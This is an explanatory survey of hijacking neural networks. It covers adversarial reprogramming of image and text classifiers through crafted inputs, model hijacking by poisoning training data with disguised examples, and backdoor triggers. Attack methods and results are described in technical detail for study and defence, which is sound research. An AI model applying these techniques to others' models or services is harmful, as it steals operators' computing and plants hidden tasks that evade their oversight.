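# Hijacking neural networks to run other people's programs

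## What it means to run a program on someone else's neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Developers train it by giving it examples of one job, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good enough. Hijacking a neural network means getting an existing network to do a different job chosen by an outsider. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) did this to photograph classifiers by changing only the input pictures, and they listed theft of computing resources from public services among the possible consequences. The range of possible jobs is wider for language models, which can in principle carry out any computer program if given a suitable prompt.

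The host network is the network that performs the outsider's computation. How much an attacker could gain from it depends on what "running a program" means inside a network. Explaining that requires a few terms from machine learning and the theory of computation.

### Networks, tokens and the context window

A neural network computes an output y = f(x; W) from an input x, where W is the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. Once a company deploys the network, W normally stays fixed and a customer controls only x. An outsider can therefore hijack the network through ordinary use only by choosing x cleverly.

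A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the list at every position with a weighted mixture of the lists at that position and earlier ones, giving more weight to lists that match better. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

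One pass through the layers yields one token. Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations*, writes this as a function called *next*, which takes any sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the following token. To get a whole answer, ordinary software around the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and calls *next* again on the longer text, until a stop token or a length limit ends the loop. This is autoregressive decoding. The weights do not change while it runs. The text does, so any intermediate result that has to survive from one step to the next must be in the text. (Implementations also store some internal results to save time, but they could recompute all of these from the text.)

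The model can read only a limited amount of text when it produces its next token. This limit is called the context window, and Meijer compares it to a computer's RAM. In early 2024, the largest models in wide production accepted between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of input, with 200,000 tokens equal to roughly 500 printed pages.

### What "can run any program" assumes

The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head over one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step the head reads the symbol under it. Given that symbol and the machine's current internal state, the table specifies the symbol to write in its place, the direction to move, and the state to enter next. A universal machine is a Turing machine whose table lets it simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine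 and its input on the tape. The universal machine is the theoretical ancestor of computers that load software.

A finite automaton has rules and states but no tape to write on. It reads its input once and retains only its current state. With ten states it cannot distinguish eleven different counts, so it cannot reliably check that a long row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. Adding states lets it handle longer rows, but any fixed number of states still has a limit.

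A system is computationally universal, or Turing-complete, if it can run any computer program, given enough time and memory. A laptop with N bits of storage has at most 2^N configurations, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton and not universal. People call it universal anyway because they can imagine adding storage whenever a program runs short.

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, the writer Gwern's catalogue of systems that turned out to be universal by accident, quotes a criterion from Christopher Langton, a pioneer of artificial-life research. A device that can never reread its earlier input or output has no memory beyond its states and behaves as a finite automaton, while one that can reread them is potentially a Turing machine. An autoregressive language model can reread its output, because that output becomes part of its input, but only within the context window.

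Suppose the software always picks the most probable token and drops the oldest one when the window is full. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000, the full window can have 10^1,000,000 different contents. Because that number is finite, the process must eventually repeat itself. A proof that a language model is universal therefore has to assume unlimited memory, and it is worth checking where that memory comes from. In practice, the more important limit is that the program, its data and its scratch work must all fit in the window together.

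### Parasitic computing

Security researchers made other people's machines compute for them through ordinary interfaces well before anyone tried this with neural networks. Freeh's *Computing with the TCP checksum* describes parasitic computing as one computer, the parasite, extracting computation from another, the host. Freeh and three colleagues at the University of Notre Dame demonstrated it in 2001 on web servers in North America, Europe and Asia, without the owners' knowledge.

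The servers' job was to test candidate answers to a logic problem. The team's worked example has sixteen true-or-false variables in eight pairs. For some pairs exactly one variable must be true, and for the others both must be. That leaves 2^16, or 65,536, candidate answers, and the parasite sends each as a separate message. (The example is easy, since one can settle each pair on its own; the team picked it to show the encoding, which they extended to harder problems.)

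The test is a routine error check in TCP, a protocol that carries web traffic. The sender splits its message into 16-bit words, adds them up, flips every bit of the sum and puts the result, called the checksum, in the message's header. The receiver adds up the words it received, plus the checksum. A number plus its flipped copy is all ones, so an undamaged message gives sixteen ones. If the result is anything else, the receiver treats the message as corrupt and discards it without notifying the sender.

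To evaluate logic with this addition, the parasite gives each variable a two-bit slot, 00 for false and 01 for true. It puts the first variable of each pair in the first word and the second in the same slot of the second word. When the receiver adds the words, a slot is 00 if both variables are false, 01 if exactly one is true and 10 if both are. The spare zero in each slot keeps a carry from reaching the next slot. The problem alone determines the correct sum, which has 01 wherever exactly one variable must be true and 10 wherever both must be. The parasite can therefore write the flipped version of that sum into every header without first solving the problem.

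For example, with two pairs, let exactly one of x1 and x2 be true, and let x3 and x4 both be true. The required sum is 0110, so the header gets 1001.

- The candidate (1, 0, 1, 1) gives the words 0101 and 0001. They add up to 0110, the header brings the total to 1111, and the receiver accepts the message.
- The candidate (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0101 twice, which adds up to 1010. With the header, and with the overflowing carry wrapped around to the end as the protocol prescribes, the total is 0100, and the receiver throws the message away.

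An accepted message went on to the web server software, which could not interpret it and sent back an error page. This reply meant that the candidate solved the problem. Getting no reply usually meant that it did not, but the message could also have been lost on the way. When the team repeatedly sent correct solutions to test how often this happened, the share that got no reply ranged from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 17,000, depending on the server.

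The parasitic computing scheme was useless as a source of free computing, because the parasite spent hundreds of machine cycles sending and receiving each message to save itself a few additions and a comparison. Parasitic computing saves computation only when the task takes more work than handing it over, and the same test applies to a hijacked network. Adversarial reprogramming does much better on this test. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, once the attacker has found the right pattern, they only have to add it to each input and look up the answer, while the network does most of the computation.

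The Notre Dame experiment also involved no break-in. It used only functions that the servers offered to everybody, and an operator could not turn them off without disconnecting the server from the internet. It is harder to decide whether such use is theft, a nuisance or neither than it is with stolen passwords, although enough parasitic messages would slow a server down for its legitimate users.

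### Weird machines

The second precedent comes from software exploitation. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) argue that a sophisticated exploit is best understood as a program. The attacker finds places where crafted input changes the target's internal state in a predictable way, turns each into a reliable elementary operation, and strings the operations together. These operations are the instruction set of an unintended computer, called a weird machine.

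One example is a memory allocator, the routine that keeps track of which blocks of memory are free. It stores its records next to the blocks themselves. If a bug lets input overwrite a record, the allocator's normal operation will later copy a value chosen by the attacker to an address chosen by the attacker. This amounts to a "move" instruction, even though the attacker supplied only data and no code. On this view, a working exploit is a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation its designers had ruled out.

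Accidental computers of this kind are common, and most are harmless. The entries in *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* include the card game *Magic: The Gathering* and PowerPoint animations, which need a user to keep clicking the only clickable object. Rebane's *x86CSS* is a working imitation of an early Intel processor, built entirely from web style sheets, the files that set a page's fonts and colours. It runs compiled C programs, with 1.5 kilobytes of memory by default. Memory often limits what these systems can do. The compression features of the image format JPEG XL can imitate a universal system, but the format appears to cut pictures into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side, which severely restricts what such a system can compute.

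Attackers can also use weird machines. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, analyzed an iPhone attack that built a small computer from over 70,000 image-decompression commands. The image format supplied the logic, and a separate bug gave that logic access to the phone's memory. For neural networks, too, it helps to consider the ability to compute separately from the ability to reach something valuable.

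### Where a program can enter

An outsider's program can enter a network through its input, its training data or its weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker controls, and its categories fit these routes well.

Putting the program in the input requires the least access. The attacker needs only what NIST calls query access, the ability to submit inputs and get predictions back, which every customer of a cloud-hosted model has. The attacker sends the program with each request, and the weights stay unchanged. The program can be plain text for a language model, but for an image classifier it is a learned pattern. Finding that pattern may require more access than using it, and Elsayed and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all the weights. Even that attacker doesn't need to be able to change them. Anyone can download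 and study a published model without being able to alter the copy that a company runs on its own servers.

An attacker who works through the training data has to act earlier. In most versions of model hijacking, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples so that the network learns a hidden second task along with its official one. This requires control over part of the training set, which is plausible when developers collect data from the open internet. The attacker doesn't need to see the weights, but does need query access later to use the hidden task. The advantage is that the task stays in the model until someone retrains or replaces it.

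The most demanding route is to change the weights themselves, which requires what NIST calls model control. Someone who can write to the weights can skip training and insert numbers calculated from a program's text, known as compiled weights. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) used this method to add circuits for exact addition, subtraction and multiplication to two openly available language models. Altering a model this way is hijacking only when the altered copy ends up in someone else's service, either because the attacker can overwrite the operator's file or because the operator downloaded the model from the attacker.

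### Computing in the network and running code on the host

Reports about "running code on an AI model" can refer to quite different events. Take a request to multiply two three-digit numbers.

The network may do the multiplication itself, with its own layers producing the digits of the product token by token, as in Sah's circuits. This is computation inside the network, and adversarial reprogramming, model hijacking and compiled weights all use it.

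The model may also be part of an agent, a system in which surrounding software acts on the model's output, for instance by running commands in a terminal. The model writes a command, and the software stops decoding, runs the command on an ordinary processor and inserts the result into the context window. In the set-up that Meijer describes, this result replaces the one that the model would have made up. An attacker who controls such a model's output can do whatever the tools have permission to do on a real machine. That can be far worse than a hijacked network, but the attacker does it through the tools, and the network need not compute anything unusual.

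A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Some file formats can hold executable code alongside the weights, and that code runs when someone loads the file, before the network processes any input. The code doesn't depend on the network, so it can run even if the network doesn't work. NIST classifies malicious code that a supplier adds to a model as a supply-chain attack.

Running a computation inside a network does not by itself give access to the host computer. Elsayed and colleagues, comparing their method with weird machines, write that reprogramming "functions only within the neural network paradigm". If a prompt made a language model imitate a complete computer, file system included, a command to delete every file would change text in the context window and leave the server's disk untouched. The outsider gets what any other customer gets, which is labels from a classifier or tokens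 from a language model, and the use of the processors that produced them.

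## Reprogramming a fixed network through its input

Adversarial reprogramming makes a network perform an attacker's task by changing only the network's input. Earlier attackers changed inputs only to cause mistakes, altering a picture slightly so that a classifier would mislabel it, either as any wrong class or as a particular one. They learned nothing from the classifier's answer. Elsayed and colleagues wanted the network to produce answers that the attacker does not already have, such as the number of squares in a picture.

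### The two maps and the program

Let f be the function that the host network computes and g the function that the attacker wants. The two functions may take different kinds of input and give different kinds of answer, so the attacker needs two converters. The input map h_f turns an input x of the attacker's task into something that f accepts. The output map h_g turns the answer of f into an answer to the attacker's task. The attack works if, for nearly every x,

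h_g(f(h_f(x))) = g(x).

Both maps have to be cheap to compute, or the attacker saves nothing. Elsayed and colleagues chose very simple ones. Their h_f puts a small picture in the middle of a large one and fills the border with a learned pattern, the adversarial program. Their h_g is a fixed lookup table from the host's labels to the attacker's. The program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M).

W is a grid of the program's adjustable numbers, not the network's weights, with three numbers for each pixel of the large picture (one per colour). M is a mask of the same size, with 0 where the small picture goes and 1 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so the mask switches the program off in the middle. The method doesn't need the mask, which only makes the pictures easier for people to look at. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, the range of pixel values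 the network expects. The finished input is X_adv = X + P, where X is the small picture padded with zeros to full size.

Finding W is ordinary training with the roles exchanged: the attacker adjusts the picture and leaves the weights alone. This takes a set of examples with known answers. For each example, let y' be the host label that h_g translates into the right answer. The attacker looks for the W that minimises

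−log Prob(y' | X_adv) + λ‖W‖².

The first term is large when the network gives y' a low probability. The second penalises large numbers in W, which keeps the program from fitting quirks of the examples, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. At each step, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each border pixel would change the loss, then adjusts W to reduce the loss. This calculation traces the effect of each change through every layer, so it requires knowing the network's weights.

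### Counting squares with an image classifier

The simplest task was counting white squares. The host network was Inception V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. One example picture is 36 by 36 pixels, with white squares in ten of the 16 cells of a four-by-four grid.

1. The attacker places the picture in the middle of a blank one of 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Inception V3 accepts. The squares now take up about 1.4% of the area.
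2. The attacker adds the program, a frame made of 264,315 learned numbers.
3. The network processes the result like any photograph and gives each of its 1,000 labels a probability. The most probable label is "ostrich".
4. The attacker consults the lookup table, in which the first ten ImageNet labels stand for the numbers one to ten. "Ostrich" is the tenth, so the answer is ten.

The frame is the same for every picture. With three squares inside it, the network should output "white shark", the third label, and with ten squares it should output "ostrich", the tenth. The pairing is arbitrary, and any ten labels would have worked. Elsayed and colleagues found the frame for Inception V3 by running 100,000 training steps on four graphics processors.

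The reprogrammed Inception V3 counted the squares correctly in 99.93% of 100,000 test pictures. Memorisation could explain this score. There are only 58,650 ways to arrange one to ten squares in sixteen places, so most of the test pictures had probably appeared in training.

### Results on six classifiers

The harder tasks used separate training and test images. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Elsayed and colleagues learned a separate program for each combination of task and classifier, using six ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the programs' test accuracies in per cent. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%.

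| Host network | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, pixels shuffled | MNIST, host with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 | 97.09 | 45.39 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 | 97.15 | 18.61 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 | 96.83 | 11.35 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 | 96.91 | 10.32 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 | 96.78 | 17.56 |
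| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 | 97.17 | 93.25 |
| Inception V3, adversarially trained | – | 97.52 | – | – | – |

Inception V3 scored 97.81% on the MNIST digits used to learn the program and 97.53% on new ones, so memorisation does not explain its accuracy. The CIFAR-10 scores were much lower, close to what simple fully connected networks achieve on the same photographs. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether a frame is too limited for this task or their search had failed to find a better frame.

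The shuffled digits test whether reprogramming works because the network reuses edge and stroke detectors it learned from photographs. Scrambling the pixels of every digit in the same order preserves the information that identifies each digit but removes its edges and strokes. The programs still worked about as well as before, and slightly better on four of the six networks, so similarity between the network's training photographs and the attacker's images cannot account for their success.

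The last row shows the result for adversarial training, a common defence in which developers add deliberately altered pictures with the correct labels to the training data so that the network learns to resist such alterations. It made almost no difference, with an accuracy on MNIST of 97.52% instead of 97.53%. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the defence prepares a network for small changes to the kind of picture it was built for, while an adversarial program can be a large change and comes with unfamiliar data. They tried it on only one network and one task, but the result gives an operator little reason to rely on adversarial training.

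A noisy frame around a digit would be easy to spot, but reprogramming also worked, with lower accuracy, when the program covered only a small area, when it was almost too faint to see, and when an ordinary photograph concealed both the program and the digit. A person checking the uploaded pictures might therefore miss the attack.

### Why a linear model resists

Changing a network's job by adding a constant to its input may seem too easy, and for some models it is impossible. A linear model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Elsayed and colleagues split its input into the attacker's data x and the program θ, and its weights into the matching parts v_x and v_θ. The output is then

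v_x·x + v_θ·θ.

Once the attacker has chosen the program, the second term is the same number for every x. The first term doesn't contain θ. The program can therefore push the model towards one answer or another, but it can't change how the model processes the data. Suppose a linear model flags a picture when twice the brightness of its left half, minus the brightness of its right half, exceeds some threshold. A program could shift the threshold, but it couldn't make the model ignore the left half.

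A deep network is different because its neurons do not simply pass on their sums. Many use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. If the program's share of the sum pushes a neuron far enough below zero, the neuron's output is zero whatever x is. A constant pattern can thus determine which neurons take part in processing the data. (In image classifiers like Inception V3, neurons in the first layer each see only a small patch, so the frame and the picture in the middle first interact in later layers.)

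### Text classifiers and black-box access

A pattern can't be added to words as it can to pixel values, so *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) uses translation instead. A function h_f replaces each token of the attacker's text with a word from the host's vocabulary, chosen according to the token and its neighbours. The program is a three-dimensional table θ with k × |V_T| × |V_S| entries, where k is the number of tokens considered at a time, and |V_T| and |V_S| are the sizes of the attacker's and host's vocabularies. With k = 5, h_f looks up the token and two on either side in θ, and each lookup gives a list of scores for the host's words. It then adds the five lists, converts the total into probabilities and draws a word.

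One host network classified English questions into six types, such as questions about a person or a location. The attacker used it to identify the origin of a surname, letter by letter, which takes a table of 397,650 numbers (5 × 66 × 1,205). The program turned "Murphy" into a meaningless string of words that included "world" and "city". The classifier labelled this string as a question about a location, which the attacker's lookup table matched to "Scottish". "Maly", a Polish name, got the same label, so it was wrongly identified as Scottish.

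Learning the table is harder than learning a frame, because an algorithm cannot change a word by a small amount. An attacker who knows the host's weights can instead feed the network weighted blends of words during training, gradually sharpening each blend until it is nearly a single word. Neekhara and colleagues also considered a black-box attacker, who knows the host's vocabulary but sees only the label it returns, and so learns by trial and error. The program proposes a string and receives a reward of +1 if the label is correct or −1 if it is not. The algorithm then adjusts the table to make strings that receive +1 more likely.

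The researchers tried fifteen combinations of host network, original task and new task. Attackers who knew the weights reached between 83.5% and 99.7% accuracy, at most about five percentage points below classifiers trained directly for the new task. Black-box attackers did worse in every combination, reaching 68.6% to 95.0%, and their training needed careful tuning.

The program has hundreds of thousands of learned numbers, so it might be solving the task with little help from the host. To test this, Neekhara and colleagues trained a very small classifier that, like the program, looks at five tokens at a time. It scored 71.5% on surnames, 83.8% on question types and 74.8% on the sentiment of Arabic tweets. All fifteen attacks with known weights beat it, but three of the black-box attacks did not, so the attacker would have done better there without the host. Even where the attack succeeds,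 the gain is doubtful for tasks this small, because the attacker needs labelled examples either way and a surname classifier that the researchers trained directly scored 99.88%.

Several of these hosts were recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and keep a memory of earlier tokens. Elsayed and colleagues had speculated that an attacker might fully program such networks, but Neekhara and colleagues used them only to assign labels.

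### When reprogramming works

The first studies suggested that the host network must already have been trained on some task. With random weights, five of the six image classifiers fell to between 10% and 45% accuracy on MNIST. Random text classifiers also did worse than trained ones in all fifteen combinations. But ResNet V2 50 reached 93% with random weights, and one random text classifier got 84.0% on the Arabic tweets, compared with 86.8% for its trained counterpart. Both groups of researchers mentioned that badly scaled random weights might instead explain the poor results, because the signal could shrink or grow too much as it passed through the layers.

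Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, tested this on networks with random weights. Modern image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, and the default settings amount to leaving these layers out. Englert and Lazić therefore passed a single batch of 50 random-noise images through each network to give these layers averages to use, then froze the network and searched for a program. They tried both a frame and a blend, in which the digit faintly covers the whole picture. The blend worked better. With the digit making up about 4.6% of the blend, five random networks scored between 88.8% and 91.8% on MNIST, and ResNet-152V2 scored 72.0%. Finding each program took 30 to 90 minutes on a desktop computer with two graphics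 cards.

Scaling therefore probably caused most of the earlier failure on random networks, at least for handwritten digits. Trained networks still did somewhat better, and accuracy on two harder image datasets was lower in several cases.

#### A theorem for random networks

Englert and Lazić also proved that reprogramming can succeed on random networks of a simple kind. These networks have one layer of k ReLU neurons and add up the neurons' outputs:

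N(x) = a_1·ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_k·ReLU(w_k·x).

The input x consists of d numbers. The weights w_j are random numbers from a bell curve, and each a_j is +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The attacker must distinguish two classes of noisy patterns. Each example starts as a fixed pattern φ of positive and negative values of equal size, or as its opposite −φ, and then each value flips its sign with probability 1/2 − τ. When τ is small, the examples are nearly pure noise. Englert and Lazić chose this model because MNIST pixels are also mostly either black or white.

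Their proof constructs the program p. Some neurons respond to φ by moving the output towards the right answer, and the rest move it towards the wrong one. A good program leaves the inputs to the helpful neurons unchanged and lowers the inputs to the unhelpful ones, so that ReLU removes most of their contribution. This requires w_j·p = 0 for each helpful neuron and w_j·p = −√(d/u) for each unhelpful one, where u is the number of unhelpful neurons. These conditions give k equations with d unknowns. If k is no greater than d and the weights are random, a solution exists with probability 1.

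The expected accuracy approaches 100% as d grows, provided that the other quantities grow at suitable rates. For example, if the network has about √d neurons, the length of the input vectors has to grow more slowly than d^(3/4). The difficulty 1/τ also has to grow, but more slowly than d^(1/4).

The theorem assumes a shallow network no wider than its input, two classes, and an attacker who knows every weight as well as φ. It proves that a program exists, but not that the usual step-by-step search would find it. Its main value is as a counterexample to the idea that a network must be trained before it can be reprogrammed.

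Training can even prevent reprogramming. Englert and Lazić consider the same kind of network after endless training, in infinitely small steps, on data whose classes are cleanly separated (any two examples of the same class point in broadly the same direction, and examples of different classes do not). Every neuron then ends up pointing in one of two directions, or vanishes. For half of all possible patterns φ, even the best program's accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing, as d grows, provided 1/τ grows more slowly than √d. Swapping the two labels in the lookup table would only move the problem to the other half of the patterns. The researchers leave to future work whether long training has this effect in practice.

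#### Gradients that pull in the same direction

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, started from a failure. They had tried to reprogram a small network that recognised handwritten Chinese digits to recognise Arabic digits instead. They expected this to be easy, but accuracy was only 19.1%. Yet when they reprogrammed EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, to recognise Chinese digits, accuracy was 98.1%.

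Their explanation uses gradients. The gradient g_i for example i is a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss on that example rises as the value increases. Let g be the average of these lists over all examples. For a small program δ, the average loss is approximately

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ·g.

The best δ moves each pixel value as far as allowed against the sign of g. With values between −1 and 1, this lowers the loss by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. The gain is large if there are many pixels to work with and if the examples agree on which way each pixel should go. Zheng and colleagues measure the agreement with

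r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖g_i‖₁),

which is 1 if no two examples want opposite changes to the same pixel value, and 0 if all their demands cancel out. (They write that it suffices for the gradients to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles. This is true of their example but not in general: the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal and give r = 1/2.)

The experiments covered fourteen reprogramming tasks. ImageNet classifiers reprogrammed to classify Arabic and Chinese digits reached at least 90% accuracy, but AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, reached only 46.0% on CIFAR-10. Similarity between the original and new tasks did not help. Networks trained on Arabic digits reached 45% to 49% on Chinese ones, and those trained on Chinese digits reached 19% to 22% on Arabic ones. A network's accuracy on the new task before reprogramming did not matter either. AlexNet gave the desired label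 for 2.5% of the Chinese digits without the program and 97.2% with it. Larger programs improved accuracy moderately. On Arabic digits, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 76.5% with the smallest frame to 90.1% with the largest.

The agreement r had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy when measured after the search for the program, but no significant relation to accuracy when measured beforehand. Englert and Lazić object that the 0.98 correlation is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. This is a serious weakness in a theory of when reprogramming works.

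The failed cases suggest why the early measurement is misleading. In the two attempts to go from Chinese to Arabic digits, r was above 90% at the start and about 5% at the end. Before reprogramming, the host tends to give nearly all the unfamiliar pictures the same label, so most examples require the same change, away from that label. A program that makes this change shifts the host's overall bias, as in a linear model, but may not help the host distinguish one digit from another.

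Zheng and colleagues conclude from their results that reprogramming works best when the new task is simple and the host network computes a complicated function. A large network trained on a small, easy dataset does not compute such a function, since its layers tend to become redundant. This fits well with the proofs of Englert and Lazić, in which a random network has many different neurons for a program to use, while one trained indefinitely has only two kinds. Nobody has proved that the same holds for realistic networks.

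#### A theory based on the quality of the host

Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, approach the question through the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing very wide networks. The kernel is a table with an entry for every pair of training examples, which measures how far an adjustment that changes the output for one example also changes it for the other. The table's eigenvalues indicate how easily training can fit different patterns of answers, and a tiny eigenvalue means that some pattern is almost out of reach. Chung and colleagues prove that the average error on the N training examples is at most

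(1/N) · σ/(σ + λ_min) · ‖Y‖²,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, Y contains the correct answers and σ is a fixed constant. The larger λ_min is, the lower the guaranteed error. They then link the eigenvalues of the reprogrammed network to those of the host, to explain why better hosts had tended to give better results in earlier experiments.

This theory covers a somewhat different method, in which the attacker or developer also trains the output map instead of using a fixed lookup table. It assumes that the host behaves like a kernel model and that the combined network is extremely wide. Chung and colleagues consider earlier theories, including Englert and Lazić's, too restrictive or too rough. They also criticize a 2021 bound by Yang and colleagues, under which the error is at most the host's own error plus a distance between the old data and the new. Such an upper bound allows good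 results on distant data, such as those on the shuffled digits, but does not predict them.

### From attack to "model reprogramming"

Most later work, under the name model reprogramming, has used the technique for the network owner's or developer's own purposes. Trained networks are usually adapted by fine-tuning, which continues training on new data and changes the weights. Reprogramming leaves the network intact for its original job and requires learning fewer numbers. Tsai, Chen and Ho applied it to medical images in 2020 with only black-box access. According to Zheng and colleagues, it did better than fine-tuning when data were scarce, and they conjecture that a small dataset can set a few numbers but not millions. Chung and colleagues list further uses, such as speech models that classify other time series and English language models that process protein sequences. Reprogramming reduces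 the work of training, but each use still requires running the entire host network.

Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, argue that model reprogramming belongs to the same family as two methods for steering language models. All of them compute O(f(I(x))), with a fixed network f between an input map I and an output map O, which is the scheme of h_f and h_g under other letters. They differ mainly in how I works:

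- In model reprogramming, an algorithm learns I, which changes the raw input or the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. O usually has to translate labels.
- In prompt tuning, an algorithm learns extra lists of numbers and puts them in front of those for the user's tokens, or inserts them in deeper layers. This requires access to the inside of the model.
- In ordinary prompting, a person writes instructions or worked examples and puts them before the user's text. Nothing has to be learned, and O is often unnecessary because the model already answers in words.

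A written instruction and an optimised frame of pixels may work by quite different mechanisms inside the network, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a complete theory is missing. Language models are clearly much easier to redirect than image classifiers. An outsider who wants a photograph classifier to count squares needs labelled examples, a long search and, for the best results, the weights. With a capable language model, the outsider can often just describe the task in a sentence, through the same interface as every other customer. Ye and colleagues note that such hand-written inputs have become more important as models have grown.

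## Planting a second task through the training data

Adversarial reprogramming is limited to what a finished network already computes. An attacker who can influence training can instead make the network learn the attacker's task along with its own. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) introduced this attack, which they called model hijacking, in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*. The attacker only adds examples to the training data, and the owner then trains as usual. The paper's main example of a vulnerable setting is federated learning, in which several parties train one model together and each contributes its own data.

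### The disguise and the label mapping

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to read handwritten digits, but the owner is training it on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes begin with airplane, automobile, bird and cat. Adding labelled digits to the training data is a problem because they would stand out among the colour photographs and the owner's model has no label "3".

The attacker solves the second problem with a label mapping, like the lookup table in reprogramming. If the attacker pairs the labels in order, 0 maps to "airplane" and 3 to "cat", so the attacker labels every 3 added to the data as "cat". The hidden task can't have more classes than the owner's model has labels.

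The disguise deals with the first problem. The attacker trains a separate network, the Camouflager, which takes a digit and a photograph and produces a new picture. It is trained to keep the picture visibly close to the photograph, and to keep the features that a publicly available image classifier extracts from it close to those of the digit. Given a photograph of a truck and a 3, it produces a picture that looks roughly like the truck but still contains enough for a network to recognise the 3. None of this uses the owner's model, so the attacker can use one Camouflager against several models.

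Once the hijacked model is deployed, the attacker disguises a new digit in the same way and submits it. If the model outputs "cat", the attacker reads it as 3. In reprogramming notation, the disguise is the input map h_f and the reversed label mapping is the output map h_g. Unlike in reprogramming, the attacker chooses both maps first, and the owner's training then fits f to them.

### Accuracy on both tasks

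Salem and colleagues hijacked ResNet18, a common image classifier, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They sorted CelebA's photographs of celebrities into eight classes by whether the person wears heavy makeup, has a slightly open mouth and is smiling. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Host's own job | Hidden task | Hidden task | Own job, hijacked | Own job, not hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
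| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 99.0 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| CelebA | MNIST | 99.5 | 81.6 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 73.7 | 85.9 | 89.7 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 56.8 or 58.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

(The paper gives two figures for the last hidden task, and one passage swaps it with the task above. The assignment here agrees with the rest of the paper.)

Hiding the digits barely affected the host model's performance on its original task. Faces and objects were harder to hide in each other, probably because the two kinds of photograph are more alike. For these, Salem and colleagues also trained the Camouflager to move each picture's features away from those of the photograph it imitates. The hijacked face classifiers performed slightly better on their original task than the clean one, perhaps because the extra data reduced overfitting. Models hijacked to classify digits were only about 10% accurate on undisguised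 digits, the same as guessing, so an owner who happened to test the model on digits would not discover the hidden task.

The attacker has to contribute much of the training data. Salem and colleagues added 40,000 disguised pictures to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so 44% of the dataset came from the attacker. For digits, 10,000 pictures (17%) worked just as well, but with only 20,000 disguised faces, accuracy on the hidden task fell from 73.7% to 63.2%. The disguise is also imperfect. Some of the same researchers later noted that the digits remain visible in the altered photographs, and a truck labeled "cat" looks wrong even without a digit in it.

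An attempt to repeat the attack had mixed results. In *CAMH*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it from the published description and tried to hide a second task, recognizing photographed house numbers, in an MNIST classifier. The hijacked model reached less than 10% of the accuracy of a network trained directly on house numbers, which is no better than guessing. The attack did better when the two tasks were swapped. This is weak evidence against the original results, because the researchers were testing a rival method and used their own code and settings. It suggests that success depends heavily on the pair of tasks.

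### How hijacking differs from a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker can plant in the same way. In the usual version, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a white square in the corner, to some training pictures and gives them all the same label. The trained network behaves normally until it receives a picture with the square, and then outputs that label regardless of what else the picture shows. With a trigger t and a chosen label c,

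f(x + t) = c for nearly every x.

The attacker knows c in advance, so they learn nothing from the answer. A backdoor is useful for making the owner's system fail at a chosen moment, for instance by getting a particular picture past a filter.

A hijacked model's answer depends on which digit the attacker has disguised, and it is usually correct for images of digits that were not in the training data. Salem and colleagues therefore regard a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the hidden task gives every input the same answer.

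Some backdoors have more than one possible output. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, describes "all-to-all" backdoors, which assign different target labels to different poisoned samples. The number of outputs is therefore not enough to distinguish a backdoor from hijacking. The attacker's goal is a clearer difference, because a backdoor attacker wants the model to fail at the owner's task, while a hijacker wants it to perform a different task correctly.

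### Other kinds of data

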